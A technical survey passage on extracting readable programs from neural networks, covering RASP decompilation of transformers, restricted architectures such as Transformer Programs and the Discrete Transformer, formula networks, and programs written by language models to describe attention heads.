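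Networks built this way are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known. Different networks can also be built to solve the same task with different programs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They hard-coded all six as transformers and made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

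A compiler can also produce data for training a network to turn weights back into programs. Baker's master's thesis *Inverse Tracr* (2023) was an early attempt to train such a network for Tracr. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer on the pairs. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original program. Matching behaviour may be easier than the 73% suggests, because about 60% of the programs in a sample of 10,000 behaved the same as another program in that sample.

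Compiled networks are much easier to decompile than trained ones because most of their weights are zero, their variables don't overlap, and they have no layer normalisation. Training produces dense weights without this order, and even a little training can change how a compiled network works. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of a sorting network by training one matrix, while freezing all other weights and penalising changes to each layer's output. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each number's place in the sorted list as a single quantity instead of using a separate dimension for every place. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles, which rules out large networks for now.

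### Writing out every path

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work on transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method starts from an exact but enormous program and cuts it down, unlike an enumerative search.

They use a dialect called D-RASP, in which `select` produces numerical scores instead of true and false. The program starts with two variables. At each position $i$, $\text{token}(i)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the token there, and $\text{pos}(i)$ marks the position in the same way. Given a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$, `select` computes a score for each position $i$ and each position $s$ up to $i$:

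$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

`aggregate` adds up the scores from one or more selectors, turns the totals into attention weights with a softmax, and averages a variable $w$:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,s)\right)}{\sum_{s' \le i}\exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,s')\right)}$$

Elementwise operations again stand for MLPs. A final operation, `project`, multiplies a variable by a matrix to give a score for each possible next token, and the program adds these scores together.

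Before they can translate a transformer into this language, they have to deal with layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Since the standard deviation depends on everything in the residual stream at once, a change in one contribution rescales all the others, and it's impossible to follow them separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a constant $\gamma'$:

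$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

This is an assumption about the network, and it can be false. If no choice of constants keeps the outputs nearly the same, the method fails.

Once the normalisation is linear, it can be absorbed into the weights, and attention scores can be multiplied out. At the start, the residual stream is $E\,\text{token} + P\,\text{pos}$, where the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the vectors that the network learned for each token and each position. If $Q$ and $K$ are now the weight matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, its score for positions $i$ and $s$ is

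$$\big(E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)\big)^\top Q^\top K \,\big(E\,\text{token}(s) + P\,\text{pos}(s)\big)$$

This is a sum of four terms, and each becomes one `select` line. The term that compares tokens with tokens has the matrix $E^\top Q^\top K E$, a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. Because the rows and columns already correspond to tokens, there is no need to search for interpretable coordinates, as Michaud and colleagues had to do for hidden states. The table's size also doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream, so a network with 256 dimensions can give the same program as one with 16.

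The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of `token` and an average of `pos`. Both join the list of variables for the next layer, so each variable stands for one path through the network, such as "the token, averaged by a head in layer 1 and again by a head in layer 3". Huang and colleagues prove that the complete program computes the same outputs as the transformer, provided the linear normalisation is exact.

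The trouble is its length. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies their number by five. If every MLP is also split into parts with one input each, the number doubles again. For a network with four layers, their formula for program length gives these totals:

| After layer | Variables | Lines so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 |
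| 2 | 200 | 1,814 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 163,614 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,181,614 |

The output step adds 20,002 lines, for a total of 16,201,616. Nearly all of the total comes from `select` lines in the last layer, where each of the four heads compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others. A one-layer network with four heads needs only 56 lines.

### Cutting the program down

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues replace a connection between two components with a constant vector and measure how the outputs change. The constant carries no information about the input, but it keeps any fixed offset that later components depend on.

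Trying connections one at a time would be slow, so they give each a gate, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for the probability that the connection stays. They train all the gates and replacement constants together to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}\big) + \lambda \sum \theta$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's, and the second is the expected number of connections left. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program and usually a less faithful one. Running the procedure with many values of $\lambda$ produces a Pareto front of program length against fidelity. The training also sets the constants for layer normalisation.

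The method prunes in stages, so it never has to write out the full program. It starts with connections between whole components, and removing one of these deletes every path that runs through it. It then expands only the surviving connections into separate paths and prunes those, and finally prunes the individual `select` terms within each head. Along the way, it tries to replace each MLP with several inputs by a sum of new single-input MLPs, because these are easier to interpret.

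The pruning preserves fidelity to the network. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the program and the network predict the same next token at every position that counted in training. They call a decompilation successful if the program matches on at least 90% of random inputs, and choose the shortest program that does.

### Replacing matrices with named operations

A pruned program still contains matrices full of decimals and MLPs of unknown purpose. The last step tries to replace them with entries from a fixed library of primitives. For matrices, the library includes:

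| Primitive | Meaning in a `select` line |
|---|---|
| `k==q` | Attend where key and query are equal |
| `k==q-1` | Attend to the key just before the query |
| `k%3==q%3==0` | Relate every third key to every third query |
| `k==BOS` | Attend to the marker at the start of the input |
| `k is last` | Favour later entries |
| `uniform selection` | Attend to everything equally |

The method tries them in a fixed order and accepts the first that keeps match accuracy above 95% of its earlier value. It then pushes the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero and whole numbers. This fitting uses the loss on the original task, so it could in principle pull the program away from the network's answers and towards the correct ones. The method guards against this by limiting how far match accuracy can fall.

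The primitives for MLPs include passing the input through unchanged, setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, and combining several tokens into one joint symbol. To test a primitive, the method fits a matrix that maps the primitive's output to the MLP's output, replaces the MLP with the result, and measures match accuracy. If no primitive reaches 90%, the MLP stays in the program as an unexplained operation, and a person has to study examples of its inputs and outputs.

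In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` matrices, 30% of `project` matrices and only 19% of MLPs, leaving most operations without a name. The sorting program, for example, has five lines, but one uses a table with more than 150 rows and columns and another is an unexplained MLP. Huang and colleagues used heatmaps to interpret the table as giving the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP as picking the strongest candidate. Their interpretation is convincing, but the automatic part of the method didn't produce it.

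### Copying a list

The program for copying a list of distinct numbers is one that the library could express completely. Without the special rules for markers, its main lines are:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))` | Attend to the previous position |
| `a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)` | Store the token found there |
| `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))` | Attend to the position whose stored token equals the current token |
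| `a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)` | Fetch the token at that position |
| `logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))` | Give that token a high score |

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6 and then a separator. The variable `a1` holds 14 at the position of 23, and 23 at the position of 6. At the separator, a special rule fetches the first number, 14. Once 14 is the current token, the program finds the position where `a1` holds 14 and fetches the number there, 23. It gets from 23 to 6 in the same way. After 6, no numbers are left to fetch, and a constant added to the scores makes the program output the end marker.

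If 14 appeared twice in the list, two positions would match and the program would average the tokens that follow them, so it works only when all the numbers are different. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models by hand and named it an induction head. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) had also proposed that transformers copy such lists this way. The new result is that an automatic method recovered the mechanism from the weights.

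Huang and colleagues decompiled the same network at two points in training. Its input lists could repeat numbers but not pairs of neighbouring numbers. The earlier program adds two selectors, one that matches the current token and one that matches the token before it, so that the position matching both stands out. By the end of training, the network had switched to an MLP that combines three neighbouring tokens into one symbol. Its accuracy had not improved, so testing its answers could easily have failed to reveal the change.

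### Counting brackets with proportions

In the task with brackets nested up to four deep, "a" is an opening bracket and "b" is a closing one, and the network must predict at each step which symbols may come next. The program for this task has only four lines. It averages `token` over the sequence so far, passes the result through an MLP, and uses the output as the scores for the next symbol.

An average gives proportions and not counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit of measurement. After "aab", for instance, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The difference between "a" and "b" equals one unit, so one bracket is open. With # for the share of a symbol, the MLP applies these rules:

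- "a" may follow if #a − #b is less than 4 × #start.
- "b" may follow if #a is greater than #b.
- The string may end if #a equals #b.

No primitive matched this MLP. Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from its outputs on sample inputs. The program's 99% fidelity is for the version that contains the original MLP, so it does not establish whether the rules predict the MLP's output on every input.

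### Which transformers they could decompile

They used small transformers in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. They trained each network on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested it on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on long inputs and counted it as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150.

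| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. The programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens, use each letter's share as its score, and apply a softmax. They also trained ten networks for this task from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program, because a D-RASP program doesn't record which head or layer performs a computation.

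The match between which networks generalise and which can be decompiled fits the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. Two of the three failures on algorithmic tasks are weak evidence for it, though, because even at the lengths they had trained on, the addition network was right on only half of its inputs and the parity network on 94%. Comparing networks trained on the same task is more useful. For counting from one number to another, a one-layer network that failed on long inputs couldn't be decompiled, while a two-layer network that succeeded on them could.

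They trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and the networks that generalised were not always the ones that could be decompiled. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled. On one task, two networks were decompiled although none of the ten generalised, and on another, all ten generalised but three could not be decompiled.

The nine successes on formal languages vary in difficulty. Three of the programs don't use attention. One is a constant, and the other two are each a single table that lists which symbols may follow the current one. The five failures include the network for brackets up to three deep, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules above gives one. Either this network computed the answer differently or the method couldn't find the program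 because the network depended on its layer normalisation. The failure on flip-flop, a language that requires remembering the most recent instruction of a certain kind, is less surprising, because theory predicts that a closely related version of RASP cannot express it.

When the method fails on a network that doesn't generalise, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network. To check whether erratic behaviour on long inputs was the cause, they took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them only on the short ones. This worked for three. For the other three, making the normalisation linear still destroyed almost all agreement with the original network, so these networks weren't implementing a simple program of this kind even on short inputs.

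### Limits of the method

A program can meet the 90% threshold and still sometimes disagree with the network, and replacing its operations with named primitives can lower match accuracy below the threshold. Final match accuracy averaged 95% across the decompiled networks, but in two published programs the primitives lowered it from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%. All these figures come from random inputs, so rare disagreements could remain undetected.

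The method assumes that the network learns a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues chose learned position vectors because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them, and many of their programs don't use positions anyway.

The assumption of linear normalisation failed most often in their experiments. Normalisation may be less of an obstacle in language models than this suggests, since Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a program recovered afterwards would describe the altered network.

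MLPs are a problem when they can't be split or matched to a primitive. If an unexplained MLP feeds an attention head that feeds another MLP, the variables between them may have no readable coordinates. This didn't happen in the experiments, but the networks had at most four layers and each had learned one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They consider it more plausible that such a model contains small programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads in real language models suggest, but they have not tested their method on a language model.

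## Networks trained so that a program can be read off

Huang and colleagues had to cut millions of lines down to a handful because ordinary training lets every component of a transformer mix everything it receives. Researchers can avoid most of that work by restricting the network before training so that each part can only learn what a line of code can express. The search after training is then small, and some designs need none. But the restricted network may learn its task less well, and the program describes that network rather than an ordinary one.

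### Transformer Programs

Lindner and colleagues' compiler gives each variable of a RASP program its own dimensions of the residual stream. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) imposed the same layout on an untrained transformer, then trained it to find the program. Most variables take one of $k$ values, and the network stores each of these as $k$ numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The residual stream starts with the token and its position as variables, and each component appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to the existing ones.

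Four choices then define an attention head: the variable it uses as query, the variable it uses as key, the variable it copies, and a rule that pairs each query value with one key value. The head copies from the nearest position whose key fits the rule, or from the start of the sequence if none does. Other heads count the positions that fit. An MLP reads two variables and returns a third, so a lookup table describes it completely.

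Discrete choices are a problem for training, which works by small changes. With eight values per variable, a head has $8^8$ possible rules, about 17 million, and no small change leads from one to the next. Friedman and colleagues therefore let the network use mixtures of the options while it trains. If $z_i$ is the learned score of option $i$, its weight in the mixture is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

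where $g_i$ is random noise that makes the network try different options, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how even the mixture is. Without the noise, options with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 37%, 33% and 30% at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, the best option gets more than 99.99%.

Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept only the best option for each choice. They translated the resulting network into Python one component at a time. This translation needs no search, and the code computes exactly what that network computes.

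On five of seven standard tasks, including sorting and reversing short sequences, the programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right. On the hardest, listing the tokens of a sequence in order of frequency, they got 75.7% right. Most of these sequences had at most eight tokens. Accuracy fell with sequences of up to sixteen tokens and a vocabulary of sixteen, and in the worst case the program was more than 50 percentage points behind a standard transformer. But the restricted network was better at finding names in news text than a standard transformer trained on the same small dataset.

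Training seems to cause more of the lost accuracy than the restrictions do. A perfect program for reversing a sequence needs only two layers with one head each. Networks of that size got 23 to 24% of tokens right when trained from random weights on the longer sequences. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three networks reached 99.9%. Leaving just the second head's rule to training brought accuracy down to about 40% or less.

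Counting correct tokens also overstates how often a program solves a task. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the method and counted whole answers. Their best initial program for ranking by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of answers, and their best for addition got 75% of tokens right but only 3% of sums. In a later experiment, an addition network that still used mixtures answered 90.5% of its test sums correctly, while the program extracted from it at that point answered 14%. The code therefore matches the network exactly only after hardening, which can destroy what the network had learned.

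Readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain some mistakes. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in a list, was right on every sampled test but answered "six" when given seven copies of the number 4. Its code counts to seven correctly, but the program could not output "seven" because no training example had included that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

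Long programs were harder to understand. The program for ranking by frequency has 2,145 lines. Lee and colleagues could trace why it listed one number twice but did not recover its overall method. Friedman and colleagues had similar difficulty with a sorting program of about 300 lines. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, and raises that number's score if it is present. The program combines many such hints, whereas the RASP program sorts by counting smaller numbers.

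Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to recover accuracy with three changes. They gradually switched to a weight formula that sets weak options to exactly zero, let a head blend its rule with graded scores when the rule was uncertain, and added position information to the numbers that heads sum. Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose from 76.4% to 80.8%. The program for classifying questions by type shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 at nearly the same accuracy.

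The evidence for better accuracy is weak. The largest gain was on counting how many distinct tokens occur equally often, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%. But the 66.8% comes from Lai-Dang and colleagues' own run of the older method, for which Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4%. When Lee and colleagues implemented the three changes themselves, average token accuracy on ranking by frequency fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. The blending also makes it less clear that the code matches the network, because the paper's code samples contain only the exact rules.

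### The Discrete Transformer

A Transformer Program treats most quantities as categories, so it has to do much of its arithmetic with tables. *Weights to Code*, by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, presents the Discrete Transformer, which is built for numbers and yields programs that contain formulas.

At each position, its residual stream is a list of ordinary numbers. The list starts with the input, every component appends one number, and no component changes an earlier entry. A component reads from the list $h$ through a selector,

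$$u = S(W, \tau)\,h$$

where $W$ holds a learned score for each entry and $S$ turns the scores into weights. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature $\tau$ from 10 to 0.1 and use the same switch between weighting formulas as Lai-Dang and colleagues. At first $u$ is a mixture of the whole list, and by the end it is a single entry.

An attention head selects one number as its query and one as its key. The network converts each number into a vector before comparing them, because multiplying the two numbers directly would be a crude comparison. To do this, it divides the range of values into bins, learns a vector for each boundary, and interpolates between the vectors at the two nearest boundaries. The head adds a learned bonus for each distance between positions, then copies a number unchanged from the position with the highest total, so it acts as a pointer.

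Small MLPs, called sub-MLPs, do the arithmetic. Each selects two numbers from the list and returns a single number, so the formula search involves only two variables. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list.

### Extracting the code

Zhang and colleagues record where each head attends instead of trying to express its weights as a formula. They then test whether the head attends a fixed number of positions back or to the largest or smallest value in a window of recent positions. Some heads do neither, but in the cases they traced, the output did not depend on those heads. For each sub-MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run PySR on them. To assemble the program, they start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining one with its definition until only inputs are left.

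For the XOR task from the first section, the published code defines these variables, with $x_1$ for the current bit and $x_2$ for the previous one:

| Variable | Source | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| $V_0$ | Input | $x_1$ |
| $V_1$ | Attention head | $x_2$ |
| $V_2$ | Attention head | $x_2$ |
| $V_3$ | Sub-MLP | $3.57\,(V_1-0.41)(V_0-0.41)-0.61$ |
| Output | Weighted sum | $-0.56V_3+0.17V_0+0.10V_2+0.07V_1$ |

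Multiplying out the sub-MLP's formula gives

$$V_3 \approx 3.57x_1x_2-1.46x_1-1.46x_2-0.01$$

and inserting this into the last row gives

$$0.99x_1+0.99x_2-2.00x_1x_2+0.01$$

The published constants have two decimals, so within rounding the formula is $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, one of the arithmetic formulas for XOR. With the published constants, its outputs on the four pairs of bits round to 0, 1, 1, 0.

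The product in this formula comes partly from PySR. The sub-MLP received only bits, so PySR had only four distinct input pairs to fit. If the sub-MLP uses ReLU, the example Zhang and colleagues give, its output is piecewise linear and can't equal a product on all real numbers. The formula is exact for bits but probably wrong for values between 0 and 1.

Both heads in this program fetch the same bit, and larger networks contain more such duplicates. For a network with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines. A small penalty on the output weights cut it to 22.

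### Results and failures

Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, and added five with continuous quantities. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24. These are the other four, with the network's typical training error calculated from its published loss:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
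| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

The errors in the last two columns are almost equal, which suggests that the networks never learned these tasks properly and that extraction was not the main problem. MIPS also failed on the first three but recovered an exact program for binary addition. The programs' errors were below 0.01 on the five continuous tasks, which MIPS can't handle because it needs clusters.

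The set of tasks favours the method. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rule PySR's default operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. MIPS had solved 21 of the 24 remaining tasks, compared with 32 of the 62 in its full benchmark. The exclusion rule doesn't explain every omission, since summing the last five numbers needs only addition but isn't among the reported tasks.

Some tasks are also easier here than they were for MIPS. The network receives ten inputs followed by the answers so far, so a running sum takes a single step, $y_t = y_{t-1} + x_t$, which adds the next input to the latest answer. The program reads that input from nine places back, so it only works for inputs of length ten. Running parity similarly becomes one XOR. The recurrent networks in MIPS had to carry the total or the parity themselves.

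As with Transformer Programs, some failures come from training rather than from limits on what the network can represent. A two-layer network with two-input sub-MLPs could compute the parity of the last three bits by applying two sub-MLPs in sequence, but it did not learn to. It learned the task when each sub-MLP had three inputs.

A harder restriction is that each head copies from only one position. Huang and colleagues' program for nested brackets averages over the whole sequence in one line, but a network with this restriction would need many layers to do the same. Zhang and colleagues added a head that takes averages and used it to recover a running mean. But someone has to suspect that a task needs averages before adding such a head, just as someone has to choose the operators in a grammar.

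### Steering the network to another algorithm

Because the restrictions determine what the network can learn, changing them can change the algorithm. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses a sub-MLP, and its program simplifies to

$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed all the sub-MLPs, the network learned a different method, in which an attention head compared the two numbers and copied the larger one.

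In a simulation of a spring, the network usually learned $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs, the network learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. The two formulas are equivalent, because the first one also gives $y_{t-1} = y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$, and substituting this into the formula for $y_t$ cancels $y_{t-2}$.

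This control is useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form. It also means that the extracted algorithm depends on both the architecture and the task.

### Networks that are already formulas

The methods so far restrict a network and then translate it. Another approach builds a network that is a formula from the start, then shortens the formula after training.

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve to a single number, and each unit adds the results it receives. The curves are splines, which consist of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. A KAN could compute the XOR of two bits with three connections. Two pass the bits on unchanged, a unit adds them to get $s$, and the third applies $s(2-s)$, which gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2. After training, the user replaces each spline with a familiar function of similar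 shape, such as a sine.

*MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) argues that an accurate KAN is too long to read, because a spline becomes more accurate only by adding knots, and each knot adds a constant. Replacing the splines shortens the formula but loses accuracy. This account comes from a paper on a rival method, but the conflict between accuracy and length does follow from the design of KANs.

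Their own network, MorphingNet, avoids splines. Each unit forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and applies a function with a few adjustable constants. One type of unit computes a ratio of polynomials, $P(z)/(1+Q(z)^2)$, whose denominator can never be zero. The other type computes

$$J(z) = \frac{e^{qL(z)}-1}{q}, \qquad L(z) = \frac{\log(1+\beta z)}{\beta}, \qquad q = \alpha + i\omega$$

with $L(z) = z$ when $\beta = 0$. In that case, if $\omega$ is also 0, the unit computes an exponential. If $\alpha$ is 0 instead, the real part of $J$ is $\sin(\omega z)/\omega$. With both nonzero it is a damped oscillation, and a nonzero $\beta$ gives power laws. Training can therefore turn an exponential into a sine gradually, whereas an evolutionary search has to swap one operator for another. Other parts of the network multiply two quantities, and penalties during training drive unneeded units to exactly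 zero.

The trained formula is accurate but usually long. Gao and colleagues shorten it with a library of rewriting rules, and accept a rewrite only if the error stays within a fixed bound. One formula, fitted to a million samples with 50 inputs each, had 48 operations and 519 constants. The rules reduced it to $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of the five inputs that mattered.

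This procedure recovered the formula behind the data in 96 of 104 test problems. The test was favourable because all 104 problems used only functions in the rewriting library. On a million samples, MorphingNet took about five minutes on a graphics processor, and Operon, a fast evolutionary program, took 123 times as long.

### Whose algorithm the program describes

All of these programs describe the restricted network. They aren't evidence about what a standard transformer learns from the same data, and the differences can be large. In the spring and maximum experiments, small changes to one architecture produced different algorithms for the same task.

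This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a program for the task, or who can use the restricted network itself. The approach has an advantage for these uses, because the code of a Transformer Program can replace the hardened network without changing its answers. It helps much less with understanding an existing language model. Training a restricted network on that model's outputs would not solve this, because the restricted network may reach the same answers by different steps.

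Building these restrictions into a new language model would avoid the problem, but so far researchers have applied them only to small networks. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) takes a looser approach and trains a transformer whose individual parts are meant to have fixed, stated meanings. In this model, 78% of the operands in the MLP layers clearly detect something in the text, as do 50% of the channels that carry the values its attention heads copy. Much of the network is therefore readable, but it isn't a program. The model also stores each concept in several copies that many other parts read, so editing a concept means changing every copy.

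## Language models that write the candidate programs

Researchers explaining an existing language model can't change the network, so they have to search a wider range of programs. One option is to allow almost any Python program and have a language model write the candidates based on a summary of what the target does.

Python has so many operations and libraries that enumerating its programs is infeasible beyond a few symbols. A language model's training restricts the search much as a grammar restricts an enumerative one, because the model mostly writes code that resembles what people have written for similar purposes. In one attempt, it can write a thirty-line program that parses a sentence, which no enumerator could reach. But the search no longer guarantees that a matching program is the shortest, and if it finds no match, even a very short one may still exist.

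### Guessing programs from inputs and outputs

In *IReEn*, Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz (2020) trained a small recurrent network to propose programs, before general-purpose language models could write code reliably. Their targets were hidden programs, rather than neural networks, written in Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. Karel has five actions, such as moving forward and picking up a marker, along with loops and conditions. They showed the network only what a hidden program did to the grid.

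For each target, they ran the hidden program on 50 random grids and showed the proposer five of the results. They then scored its 50 most likely programs on all 50 grids. If the best program failed on any, they showed the proposer examples it had failed on and asked again, for ten rounds in all. They counted a target as recovered if the final program agreed with it on 100 new grids. They recovered 78% of targets, compared with 70% when the proposer had only one round.

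The extra rounds helped most with complicated targets. The recovery rate rose from 32% to 56% for programs that combine several loops or conditions, whereas programs made only of actions were almost always recoverable in one round. Random inputs may rarely trigger a particular branch of a program, so a first guess can easily leave it out. The examples on which that guess fails then reveal the missing branch.

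### Programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to write programs for all 1,664 attention heads in four models. BERT-base and GPT-2-small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3.2-3B has 672. Each program has to predict its head's attention matrix from the text alone, without the residual stream vectors that the head uses to compute it.

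They recorded the attention matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. For each head, a prompt of about 4,000 tokens lists which words attend to which in several sentences, grouped from the strongest links to the weakest. In the example sentence from one published prompt, for a head in GPT-2's first layer, every listed word gives more than 96% of its attention to itself. The full stop gives most of its remaining attention, about 2%, to an earlier quotation mark. The prompt includes a suggestion to look for patterns based on position, syntax or both, and a request for a Python function that turns a sentence into a matrix. Each row must sum to 1 and, for models like GPT-2, no word may attend to a later one.

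The functions can call spaCy and NLTK, two packages for analysing language. This makes syntactic patterns easy to express, but a single line that calls a trained parser is more complex than it looks. Each function also receives the whole sentence at once, so it can use later words to decide where an earlier word attends, which a head in GPT-2 cannot do.

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its matrix $\hat{A}$ with the real matrix $A$:

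$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

This is the intersection over union (IoU) that Mu and Andreas used for single neurons, extended from yes-or-no masks to fractions. Suppose that at some position a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first word and 0.2 to the previous word, while the program gives everything to the first word. Taking the smaller of the two values for each word gives a sum of 0.8, and taking the larger gives 1.2, so the IoU for that row is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If the program puts a share $s$ of the attention in the right place, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$. An IoU of 0.69 therefore corresponds to about 82% of the attention being in the right place.

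The language model revises each program once, using the sentences on which the program scored best and worst, with the real and predicted attention side by side. The version that scores higher on held-out sentences goes into a library. Hayes and colleagues then try the programs in the library on every head and assign each head the one that fits it best.

This last step raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. It gave 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads, and all but one of TinyLlama's 704, a program written for some other head. Claude Sonnet 4 was evidently better at writing a varied pool of programs than at working out what a particular head does, and much of the final fit came from simply comparing scores.

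The whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

### How well the programs fit

The paper gives two different means for the best programs in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, one in its main text and one in its appendix:

| Model | Mean IoU in the main text | Mean IoU in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | – |

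BERT did much worse, with low scores for most of its heads. Each word in BERT can attend to words before and after it, so a program has more positions to choose from and more chances to pick the wrong one.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to describe because each of their many heads has a narrower job. This is consistent with GPT-2 scoring lower than TinyLlama in both columns, but three models that differ in more than size are weak evidence for a trend. The appendix also describes Llama's scores as generally moderate next to GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with Llama having the highest mean in the table.

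An uninteresting program can also score high. Many heads in GPT-2 are well described by programs that attend mostly to the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, often on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. Programs based on syntax are more common in the middle layers. A substantial fraction of heads have an IoU below 0.6 even with the best program in the library.

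### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention matrices of some heads with ones produced by programs, leaving the rest of each head unchanged. They started with the heads with the highest IoU and measured perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probability to the actual text. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by an average of as little as 16%.

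They compared this with two alternatives. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced. This shows that the models are sensitive to what replaces these heads, but it is a weak baseline because a wrong program adds misleading information to the residual stream.

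The second alternative, deleting the heads by setting their output to zero, is a harder baseline to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, probably because the first heads to be replaced are mostly attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model.

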